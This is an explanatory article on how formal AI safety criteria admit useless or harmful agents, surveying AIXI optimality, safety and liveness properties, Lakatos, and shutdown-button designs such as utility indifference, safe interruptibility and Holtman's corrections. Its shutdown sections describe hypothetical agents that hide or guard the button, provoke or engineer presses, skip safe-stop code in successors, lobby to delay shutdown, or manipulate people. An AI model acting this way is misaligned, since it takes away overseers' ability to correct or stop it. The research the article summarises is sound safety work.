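# Useless and harmful agents that satisfy formal definitions of AI safety

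## What it means for the wrong agent to satisfy a definition

In research on AI safety, a formal criterion is a mathematical condition that classifies certain agents, policies or models as having a desired property. The property might be that a system lets its operators switch it off, answers questions honestly, or leaves its surroundings largely unchanged. The desideratum is the informal requirement, stated in ordinary language. The criterion is an attempt to express the desideratum precisely enough to prove theorems about it and check systems against it.

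Attempts to define AI safety formally often fail in the same way. A researcher writes down a criterion, and then somebody, sometimes the same researcher, describes a degenerate satisfier, which is an agent that meets the criterion but plainly lacks the property it was meant to capture. Some of these agents never do anything, and others do what the criterion was meant to rule out. Researchers have found degenerate satisfiers in designs for shutdown buttons, methods for inferring what people want from what they do, penalties on side effects, criteria for honest answers and measures of human power.

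### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the criteria concern agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. For example, a cleaning robot might work in a hall where a vase stands on a low shelf. The robot can drive, sweep or wait, and it receives a reward of 1 for each patch of floor it sweeps clean. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it can observe. The robot's policy could be "sweep if the floor ahead is dirty, otherwise drive on" or "always wait".

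The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. In the hall, a state could include the robot's position, the dirty patches and the condition of the vase.

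A reward applies to a single step, while a utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose the last dirty patch lies behind the vase. Cleaning it has utility 1, breaking the vase has utility −20, and one trip in ten ends with the vase broken and the patch still dirty. The trip has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, against 0 for staying put, so a robot that maximises expected utility stays put. If breaking the vase had utility −5 instead, the trip's expected utility would be 0.4 and the robot would go.

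### Three ways for a criterion to fail

Let C be the set of policies that meet a criterion, and let P be the set of policies that have the property the criterion is meant to capture. The claim that the criterion suffices for the property means that every policy in C is also in P, so a single policy in C but outside P refutes it. This holds even if the policy is contrived or nobody would build it, because the claim covers every policy that meets the criterion. The counterexample does not refute the converse claim, that every policy with the property meets the criterion. If the converse is true, the criterion can still be used to rule out policies that fail it.

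Suppose we want a robot not to break a vase, and somebody proposes the criterion "the vase breaks at most once". Every policy meets this criterion, since a vase cannot break twice. The criterion is vacuous, so the robot's owner learns nothing from finding out that the robot meets it.

A better attempt is "the vase never breaks while the robot's wheels are turning". This excludes some policies, such as driving into the shelf at full speed and carrying on. But a robot that never leaves its charger also satisfies it. That robot is a useless satisfier, because it does no harm but is also no use. A robot that nudges the vase off the shelf and brakes before the vase hits the floor satisfies the definition too. That robot is a harmful satisfier, which is an agent that does what the author wanted to exclude, or at least has an incentive to do it.

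It matters which failure one has found, because the repairs differ. Adding a clause to a vacuous criterion yields exactly the added clause, so the original may as well go. Against the robot on the charger the usual remedy is a usefulness condition, a clause that requires the agent to achieve something, for instance a clean hall within the hour. That clause does nothing about the nudging robot, which may sweep very well. A harmful satisfier usually means that the author has misdescribed the property itself. (The line between useless and harmful also depends on the setting. An agent that never acts is harmless only where nobody relies on it.)

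### A criterion that every policy meets

Vacuity is easy to see in the vase example but can be hard to see in respectable theory, such as the work on AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that no computer can run. It starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every computable environment, roughly any environment that a program could simulate. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them, counting later rewards for less. The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.

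Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that policies based on Bayes mixtures are Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter described this as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

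For each policy, the proof constructs environments that favour it. For example, the class contains an environment that favours the robot that always waits over a rival that begins by sweeping. In this environment, waiting at the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and any other first action leads to 0 for ever. The environment is contrived, but a short program can simulate it, so it belongs to the class. The rival does worse there, so it does not beat the waiting robot in every environment.

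The general argument has the same shape. Let π be any policy and π̃ a rival that supposedly dominates it. The two must part at some step *k*, after some shared history. Define an environment μ that first reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 for ever after π's action and 0 for ever after any other. Up to a constant factor, the difference in value between the two policies in μ is

$$V_\mu^{\pi}-V_\mu^{\tilde\pi}=\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t>0,$$

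where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of the reward at step *t*. So π̃ does not dominate π after all. The environment is computable even when π is not, because a program for it has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments".

The class is very large and nobody expects to meet a buddy environment in practice, but shrinking the class helps less than one would hope. Leike and Hutter note that μ is only a finite-state, partially observable Markov decision process, the ordinary textbook model with part of the state hidden from the agent, so Pareto optimality is trivial in much smaller classes too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats both the theorem and this remark.

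A natural repair is to stop treating all environments alike. "Balanced" Pareto optimality weights each environment by the prior and requires a policy to achieve the highest average value. This criterion excludes many policies once the prior is fixed, but which ones it excludes depends on the prior chosen. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their example is the policy "do nothing". They build on what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives heavy weight to an environment where the first departure from the chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. They concede that the machines used to define such priors are unnatural, and report that an earlier attempt to define a natural machine failed.

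Another candidate in the same paper, weak asymptotic optimality, allows behavior worse than idleness. It requires that the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its current position, averaged over time, shrink to zero. An agent can meet this requirement by walking into a trap, a part of the environment with low rewards and no way out, because the best attainable value there is low and easy to match.

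### Safety properties and the idle system

Computer scientists ran into the do-nothing problem long before anyone worried about AIXI. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proving the correctness of programs with several processes running at once requires proving two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something will not happen, and a liveness property requires that something must happen. Partial correctness, his example of a safety property, means that a program that starts with the right input cannot stop with the wrong output. A program that runs forever satisfies this because it never stops, so one must also prove termination, which is a liveness property.

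Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it does so at an identifiable and irreparable point:

$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P.$$

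Here $\sigma_i$ is the first *i* states of σ, and β ranges over all infinite continuations. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β with αβ in P.

The definition explains why doing nothing is such a good way to satisfy prohibitions. A system that does nothing has one execution, its initial state repeated forever. If the bad thing is an act, it never occurs in that execution. *Session 9 Liveness*, a chapter of Lamport's online tutorial, gives the standard example. A critical section is a stretch of code that only one process may run at a time, such as code that updates a shared file. Mutual exclusion requires that two processes never be in their critical sections at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially meets this requirement. Engineers have developed automatic checks, called vacuity checking, for specifications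 that hold for such empty reasons.

An idle system does not satisfy every safety property, though. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and a deadlock is a situation in which nothing can move. They also count "the value of x differs in any two successive states", which an idle system violates at its second state. Their definition implies that adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property that an idle system violates. "The hall is eventually clean" is a liveness property, because no finite delay can violate it. "The hall is clean within the hour" is a safety property, and the robot on the charger violates it after sixty minutes. This is a reason to put deadlines or thresholds into usefulness conditions.

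Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for example, is partial correctness together with termination. Someone who lists only what must not happen may therefore have specified only part of what they wanted. The set of all executions, which is the vacuous criterion again, is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property.

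The results carry over only partly to AI. Many criteria in AI safety compare expected utilities, or compare what an agent does with what it would have done in other circumstances, so they are not sets of single executions. Lamport also uses the word "safety" much more narrowly, so a program that lets a patient die by doing nothing may still have every safety property required of it.

Alpern and Schneider used examples to defend their definition of liveness against rivals. One rival, "absolute liveness", requires that any execution with the property still has it when any finite beginning is added. They tested this on the property "every request is eventually served". An execution with no requests and no service has this property, but if a single request is added at the start, that request is never served. The rival definition therefore excludes a property that everyone regards as a liveness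 property. This is the opposite of admitting a degenerate satisfier, because the definition leaves out something it should include. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that a definition of liveness is correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. They wrote that anyone who wanted a stricter definition should produce a property that meets Alpern and Schneider's definition but does not seem to be liveness.

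### What to do with an awkward example

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) studied how this kind of argument goes in mathematics through a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The class discusses Euler's conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for polyhedra, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Cauchy, in which one removes a face, stretches the remaining surface flat, cuts it into triangles and takes the triangles away one by one, keeping track of V − E + F throughout.

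Then a pupil produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow, for which the sum is 4. A solid shaped like a picture frame comes later, and its sum is 0. One pupil wants to give up at once because "a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten", but the others try to save something.

Delta's way is to exclude the example by decree, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. The hollow cube is not really a polyhedron, Delta says, because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. When someone then joins two tetrahedra along an edge and gets 3, Delta adds a clause to the definition, and another clause for the picture frame. A classmate suggests that Delta simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem safe and empty. (According to Lakatos's footnotes a nineteenth-century author did suggest this. The hollow cube, for its part, had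 come from a mineral collection, where a geometer had seen one crystal enclosed in another. Not every monster is a fantasy.)

A second response is to accept the example and restrict the claim. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the pupil Beta proposes that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Beta adds another exception when reminded of the joined tetrahedra, and finally limits the claim to convex polyhedra, those without dents. The teacher objects that Beta has no guarantee that the list of exceptions is complete, and that the final restriction may exclude many polyhedra for which the formula is true.

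The teacher prefers to go back to the proof and look for the step that fails for the example. The proof had assumed that removing a face always allows the rest to be stretched flat, which is not true of the picture frame. So the teacher restricts the theorem to polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way. A pupil refutes the new version with a small cube sitting on top of a larger one. This solid can be stretched flat after a face is removed, yet 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The problem is the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube, which a single diagonal does not cut in two, so "every diagonal cuts its face in two" becomes another condition.

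The class of solids that emerged from this was worth having. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) identifies it as the polyhedra that one can deform into a sphere, but objects that Lakatos gave his own method too much credit for such changes.

One can respond to counterexamples to the vase criterion in the same ways. One can say that a robot on its charger is not really an agent, or restrict the criterion to robots already known to be good cleaners. One can also look for the unspoken assumption that the nudging robot exploits, which is that damage happens while its cause is in motion. The repaired criterion is that the vase must not break because of anything the robot did, which requires a definition of "because". The third response looks like the best one here, as it does in Lakatos, but it is harder to carry out. The teacher in Lakatos had a proof to inspect, whereas there is usually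 no proof that a safety criterion delivers the desideratum, because the desideratum is informal. Whoever proposes the criterion therefore has to search for the hidden assumption in an intuition.

A degenerate satisfier differs from both reward exploitation and an impossibility theorem. Suppose a developer trains the cleaning robot on its reward of 1 per clean patch, and it learns to tip out its own dustbag and sweep the floor again. This is reward exploitation, an observable event that depends on how the training went. A degenerate satisfier is a fact about a definition. One can prove on paper that such an agent exists before any robot is built, and training may never produce it. The danger becomes practical when the criterion itself is the training target, because training then searches among the agents that satisfy it, and nothing in the criterion favours the good ones. An impossibility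 theorem shows that no agent meets the conditions. Leike and Hutter's survey of optimality notions includes an example alongside the trivial Pareto criterion: strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's shortfall to vanish outright and not merely on average, is unattainable in the class of all computable environments. An impossibility theorem forces an author to give up a condition, while a degenerate satisfier usually means adding one or starting again.

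## Utility indifference and the agent that arranges its own shutdown, 2010 to 2019

One of the first AI safety properties to be formalized was that an agent should let people switch it off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI with uncertain motives and a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint of defection. A capable AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, even if it has no survival instinct. If it wants to produce paperclips, for example, it expects fewer of them after an explosion. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

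### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves these behaviors in any agent it builds. They chose shutdown, a crude form of correction, as a test case because it is easy to model, and did not expect anyone to fit a literal shutdown button to a real system.

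Soares and colleagues first considered an obvious alternative, adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. A penalty needs a definition of deception, and an agent that stands to gain from misleading its programmers will search for ways of influencing them that the definition doesn't cover. They thought that running such a search is a mistake even if one expects it to fail. They write that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, one does not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a utility function that gives the agent no incentive to resist shutdown.

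The model has three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation $o$, which tells it what they did. A set called Press contains the observations that include a press. Finally the agent takes a second action, $a_2$. The programmers have two utility functions. $U_N$ is a first attempt at specifying the agent's normal work, and they do not fully trust it. $U_S$ rewards shutting down. The task is to combine these into one utility function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

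1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The last condition requires the agent to be useful. Without it, a utility function that rewards the agent for immediately switching itself off and staying off would satisfy the other conditions.

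### Too small and too large a reward for shutting down

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. If $U_S$ assigns a fixed value $c$ to shutting down after a press, and less to anything else, the agent shuts down when it should, whatever the value of $c$. But $c$ also affects whether the agent prefers, beforehand, that the button be pressed.

Suppose the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and that normal work is worth 10 if they do not. The agent could first hide the button, which costs 1 unit of work and reduces the probability of a press to 0.1. Working normally then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and hiding the button has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*. Hiding is better if *c* is below 7.75. This is an instance of Theorem 1 in the paper, which concerns any action $a^-$ that is worth less than a default action $a^*$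 when nobody presses the button but makes a press less likely. The agent chooses $a^-$ whenever the reward for shutting down is below

$$\zeta = v_N(a^-)-\frac{p(\text{no press};a^*)\,\chi}{\delta},$$

where $v_N$ is the value of an action if nobody presses the button, χ is what $a^-$ costs in these terms, and δ is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a press.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. Suppose the agent can raise the probability of a press to 0.9 by breaking something to alarm the programmers, again losing 1 unit of utility. Its expected utility is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is higher than that of normal work if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues considered this case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to convince the programmers to press it.

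In this example, any *c* between 7.75 and 10.25 prevents both kinds of interference. The less utility the agent loses by interfering, the more this interval shrinks towards 10, the utility it could get if nobody pressed the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the paper, points out that the same reasoning applies beyond shutdown. Anyone who maximises expected value will give up a little to make the better of two outcomes more likely, unless the two are equally good.

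A programmer who sets *c* to 10 in advance may choose the wrong value, because the right one is hard to know before the agent is running and changes over time. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose if the button is pressed. If things go badly instead, the agent will prefer that the button be pressed.

### Paying the agent the difference

The remedy is to let the compensation depend on what the agent has done. Soares and colleagues adapted a technique of Armstrong's and defined

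$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin\text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in\text{Press.}\end{cases}$$

The correction term $f$ has to make the expected utility the same in both cases, for every first action:

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid O\in\text{Press};a_1].$$

The first part of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have achieved without the press, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since $f$ does not depend on the second action, it does not affect what the agent does after a press. The agent then maximises $U_S$, so it shuts down (Theorem 3).

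To find out what the agent does before it sees the button, write $q$ for the probability of a press after $a_1$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]+q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid O\in\text{Press};a_1]+f(a_1)\big).$$

By the definition of $f$, the bracket equals $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]$, so $q$ drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1].$$

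By Theorem 4, the agent's first action is the one with the highest normal utility, conditional on nobody pressing the button. In the earlier example, normal work is now worth 10, and hiding the button and alarming the programmers are worth 9 each, however they affect the probability of a press, so the agent does its normal work.

So to make a press more or less likely, the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, in the cases without a press. The theorem rules out only this formalised kind of manipulation. It does not prove that the agent has no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Soares and colleagues warn that their formula is neither a necessary nor a sufficient description of manipulation. An agent might spend extra effort on making a sub-agent corrigible, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. That action fits the formula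 but is harmless. The formula also misses manipulation that does not require the agent to give up any of this utility.

The problem is how the model calculates the value of an action when nobody presses the button. This value is a single number if the observation contains only the button's state, but if the observation also contains other information, the value is an average over all the cases in which nobody presses. The agent can then raise the average by changing which cases those are.

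### The coin and the arm

Suppose the agent will observe the button together with the result of a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 under $U_N$ and tails is worth 0. The agent can either watch the coin or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands on tails.

If it watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\text{watch}]=0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5.$$

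If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands on heads. Conditional on no press, heads is certain, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\text{arm}]=1\times10+0\times0=10.$$

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair and true normal utility still averages 5, but the compensation has changed. After tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction term then gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, which is now 10. The agent in Theorem 4 is a harmful satisfier because it meets the formal condition and arranges its own shutdown.

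If the arm will press the button whenever the agent loses, the agent will gamble however unlikely the prize is. For example, it prefers a one-in-a-million chance of 11 to a certain 10. If somebody else has installed an arm that presses on heads, the agent wants to remove it, because conditional on no press the coin would always land on tails. The agent therefore has incentives to cause some presses and prevent others. Soares and colleagues give more harmful examples. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after an event that $U_N$ rates very highly has an incentive to change the programmers. An agent without access to its button may commit itself to acting destructively after every disappointment, so that somebody presses the button in exactly those cases.

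They compare this with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, a policy the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news". The arm cannot make the coin land on heads, but it makes "nobody pressed the button" good news about the coin.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the problem with a casino game, although the game has a slightly different fault. An attendant tosses a coin and puts $100 in a blue box if it lands heads, or nothing if it lands tails. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, in which case the player gets a red box containing $50. Before seeing the coin, the player does not care about the button. When the attendant shows that the coin landed tails, the player wants to press it. The compensation is now out of date, and recalculating it after every piece of news repairs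 the game. Soares and colleagues require this of $f$ when an agent makes many observations. Recalculation does not help with the arm, because the news about the coin and the news about the button arrive together, leaving no time to recalculate between them.

### Successor agents that ignore the button

The second failure concerns what the agent builds. Suppose it has to write the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It can include a function that safely halts the machines after a shutdown command, but including it takes a little time. Say the normal utility is 10.001 without the function and 10 with it. If somebody presses the button, $U_S$ is 0 for the safe version and −1,000,000 for the other.

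The agent writes the version without the function. By Theorem 6, if one action scores higher on $U_N$ without a press and another scores higher on $U_S$ after a press, the agent takes the first, however small its advantage and however much damage it does after a press. This follows directly from Theorem 4, because $U_S$ no longer appears in the agent's expected utility. The correction term offsets the damage. For the unsafe version it is 10.001 + 1,000,000, so the agent still expects a total of 10.001 after a press.

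In another game from the same guide, a player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box the player gets, but the attendant first tops up the blue box until it matches the red one, so the sensible player puts everything in the red box. An agent in charge of a fleet of drones is in the same position. If ensuring that the drones will land safely after a press takes any resources, the agent will not do it.

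*Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related defect in Armstrong's first version. That version added to the shutdown utility an offset equal to the best expected utility attainable under normal work minus the best attainable under shutdown. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected to the minus sign. If the agent can foresee how the offset will change, it loses nothing by removing its shutdown function, because the offset rises by as much as the expected shutdown utility falls. If it doesn't account for those changes, it will disapprove of what its later self does. The entry gives the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

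Soares and colleagues thought this failure harder to fix than the coin, because it exposes a conflict between two desiderata. A true maximiser of $U_N$ would take the extra 0.001, since $U_N$ places no value on stopping. If the agent must behave exactly like such a maximiser until it sees a press (desideratum 5), it cannot also give up utility to keep its successors obedient (desideratum 4). Designers must therefore decide how much normal work the agent should sacrifice to remain stoppable. The sacrifice needs a limit, because without one the agent might use up its resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked.

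*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent has a motive to interfere with the teaching, because its current values favor some future values over others. Armstrong presented an "indifferent" agent that avoids this. Soares and colleagues report that his version of indifference does not have the fault in Theorem 6, but that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so accepts bad gambles.

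### Holding the probability of a press fixed

Arbital describes a proposal that does without compensation. It gives normal utility and shutdown utility fixed weights, for example 0.75 and 0.25, regardless of the actual probability of a button press. An agent that treats this probability as fixed should have no incentive to change it.

The agent still builds the arm. The normal part of its calculation is 0.75 × 5 if it watches the coin and 0.75 × 10 if it builds the arm, because the calculation still conditions on there being no press. In Arbital's example, an asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 0.99. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It assigns a press a probability of 0.25, so it calculates as if this commitment had reduced the probability of impact to 0.25.

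Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent choose a "stable" action, one that is best if the agent assumes a press has probability *q* and that actually leads to a press with probability *q*. In the simple form of this rule, there may be no such action. Suppose the asteroid has a 0.99 probability of hitting. If the agent assumes *q* is 0.1, its best plan is to press if and only if the asteroid hits, which makes the actual probability of a press 0.99. If it assumes *q* is 0.99, its best plan is to press if and only if the asteroid misses, which lowers the actual probability to 0.01. Assuming 0.01 then makes the first plan best again.

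### Intervening instead of conditioning

These designs all condition on nobody having pressed the button. Conditioning discards every case with a press, so if the arm presses the button when a coin lands tails, only the cases with heads remain. To intervene, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to suppose that something from outside holds the button up. This changes the cause of the button's position but leaves the coin as it was. Pearl writes do(¬*B*) for an intervention that prevents the press *B*.

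Soares and colleagues had suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, and recomputing the example shows why. If something holds the button up, the coin still lands on heads half the time, with or without an arm pushing against the button:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid do(\neg B);\text{watch}]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid do(\neg B);\text{arm}]=0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5.$$

The arm brings no gain, so if it costs anything at all to build, the agent does not build it.

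Olah and Taylor's full proposal used interventions in this way, and in 2016 Taylor examined a version of causal indifference that needs no special operator. The post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, introduces a three-sided die that the agent cannot see. With a tiny probability ε, the die shows *a*, and a hidden mechanism prevents the button from going down. With the same probability it shows *b*, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise it does nothing and the button works as usual. The agent gets utility only in the two rare cases, $U_N$ in case *a* and $U_S$ in case *b*, with weights *q* and 1 − *q*. Its expected utility is roughly

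$$\varepsilon\big(q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid do(\neg B)]+(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid do(B)]\big).$$

In both cases the mechanism overrides any physical force on the button, so the agent has no reason to press it or to guard it. Before the press, the agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows which utility function applies.

The weights also affect the conflict between usefulness and obedient successors. Suppose an action gains *g* in normal utility but does damage *d* to shutdown. With *q* = 1 the agent always takes it, as in Theorem 6, but with *q* = 0.5 it takes it only if *g* is larger than *d*. The designer can therefore choose how much normal utility the agent will give up to remain stoppable, but for any *q* below 1 the agent no longer behaves exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ before the press.

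Taylor's two problems both arise because the agent cares only about worlds that almost never happen, in which the button's position doesn't depend on what people want or how hard they push. Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that wins it 1 unit if the programmers push the button and it stays up, but loses it 100 if they push and the button goes down. This is a terrible bet, because buttons ordinarily go down when people push them. But the agent values normal utility only in worlds where the button is stuck in the up position, and in those worlds it cannot lose the bet.

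The other, worse problem is that the agent has an incentive to make sure beforehand that people will not resist after the button fails, for example by manipulating them psychologically. If people push the button and it stays up, they will try to stop the agent by other means, perhaps with bombs, which would reduce $U_N$ in exactly the worlds where the agent cares about it. The agent therefore respects the button but undermines every other way of stopping it. Taylor considered it brittle and unrealistic to solve this by telling people not to use bombs in that case. Taylor preferred to find an indifference method that does not rely on a causal counterfactual, but was unsure whether one exists.

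### Learning algorithms that overlook interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts from existing learning algorithms. It considers a reinforcement learner that a human operator sometimes has to stop with a "big red button". The agent may learn from these interruptions and start to avoid them. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy it would have learned without interruptions.

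Whether this holds depends on how an algorithm estimates the value of a situation. Suppose a cleaning robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 8, and its operator stops it on half its short-route trips, which then earn nothing. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, learns from the actions the robot actually carries out, including interruptions. Its estimate for the short route falls to about 5, so the robot switches to the long one. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, values each situation by the best action available in the next one. An interruption does not change what that action would have earned, so the estimate for the short route stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so too. They also showed how to make ideal agents like AIXI safely interruptible.

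*Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a short online post, connects this result with the earlier designs. If an agent's reward $R_0$ and policy $\pi_0$ are changed to $R_1$ and $\pi_1$, the compensatory reward that removes any motive to resist is $V(R_0\mid\pi_0)-V(R_1\mid\pi_1)$, the difference between the agent's own valuations. An interruption changes only the policy, and a Q-learner's valuations do not depend on the policy it is following, so the difference is zero and no compensatory reward is needed.

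The criterion covers less than the word "interruptible" suggests. It compares what an agent learns with and without interruptions, but does not test whether the agent would disable the button after working out what the button does. According to Arbital, Q-learning succeeds because it cannot represent the possibility of an interruption and so never learns to avoid one. An agent with general intelligence would probably not have this limitation. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent cannot rewrite itself. A commenter on *All the indifference designs*, a catalogue of the proposals, asks which of them an agent would leave in place if it had a button to remove them.

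*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) separated three aims that earlier work had not distinguished. The first is to make the agent's rewards depend on an event without giving it a motive to change the probability of that event. The second is "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as if an event could never happen. The third is a "seamless transition" from one reward function to another, in which the agent acts as if it had not anticipated the change. The 2015 design was meant to achieve the first aim and produced effective disbelief as a side effect. An agent that behaves as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to make the construction machinery stoppable. In another application, however, a designer may want the same disbelief.

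### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first released in 2019), the independent researcher Koen Holtman went back to compensation and tried to make it work, using proofs and a simulator. The example is set in a car factory, where an agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones at each step. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars are a bad idea and press a button. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

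In Holtman's simulated factory, an agent without any correction lobbied to delay the button press, and with enough lobbying power it kept people from pressing the button for all 25 steps of the simulation. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. As in Theorems 1 and 2, the agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5, for an earlier one when it was 2.5, and not at all when it was exactly 2.

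Holtman's correction function is

$$f_c=V(R'_N)-V(R_S),$$

where each *V* is the expected future reward from the state of the world at the moment of the press. $R'_N$ is the normal reward, possibly with an extra term, and $R_S$ is the reward that applies after the press. These are the same two parts as in the 2015 formula, a bonus and a deduction, but Holtman does not condition on whether there was a press and does not go back to the time before it. In the coin example, the arm presses after tails, and from there normal work is worth 0, so the agent receives 0. The arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

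Holtman ran a version of this example in which the agent could take a gamble that doubled its car production for one step if it won and cut it to nothing if it lost. The gamble came with a free arm that pressed the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 correction gambled at all the odds tested, down to a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent rejected the gamble below 50 per cent, was indifferent at 50 and accepted it above. So it no longer misjudged the odds, but when they were good it still took a gamble that would lead it to press its own button if it lost. Holtman's answer is to make such arms expensive, so that an agent that can take the gamble without the arm will do so.

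The simulations revealed another problem with conditioning. If the agent is certain that people will press the button at the next step, the reward it would get given no press is undefined, because that event has probability zero. Removing the conditions but still calculating from the step before the press was not enough, because the agent then counted its last action twice. It valued nine petrol cars at +2 each under one reward function and −2 each under the other, and so collected a bonus of 36 at the press. With enough lobbying power, it lobbied to collect the bonus sooner.

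Holtman argues that the earlier failure with successors was partly due to the model. Soares and colleagues had placed the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing could damage it, so their agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world and proved that, under certain conditions, the agent has an incentive to preserve even the part that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed. This is because the deduction is calculated for a successor with the original $R_S$. A successor with a corrupted $R_S$ would earn less than the deduction, and the compensation would not cover the gap.

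The agent has no incentive to protect equipment it needs only after the button is pressed, because losing that equipment reduces its expected utility and the deduction by the same amount. In one simulation, a process was going to disable electric car production at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car to prevent it. The agent kept the car and produced nothing after step 10. It was also indifferent between a second assembly line that would stop on command and one that would not. These results show a weaker form of the problem in Theorem 6.

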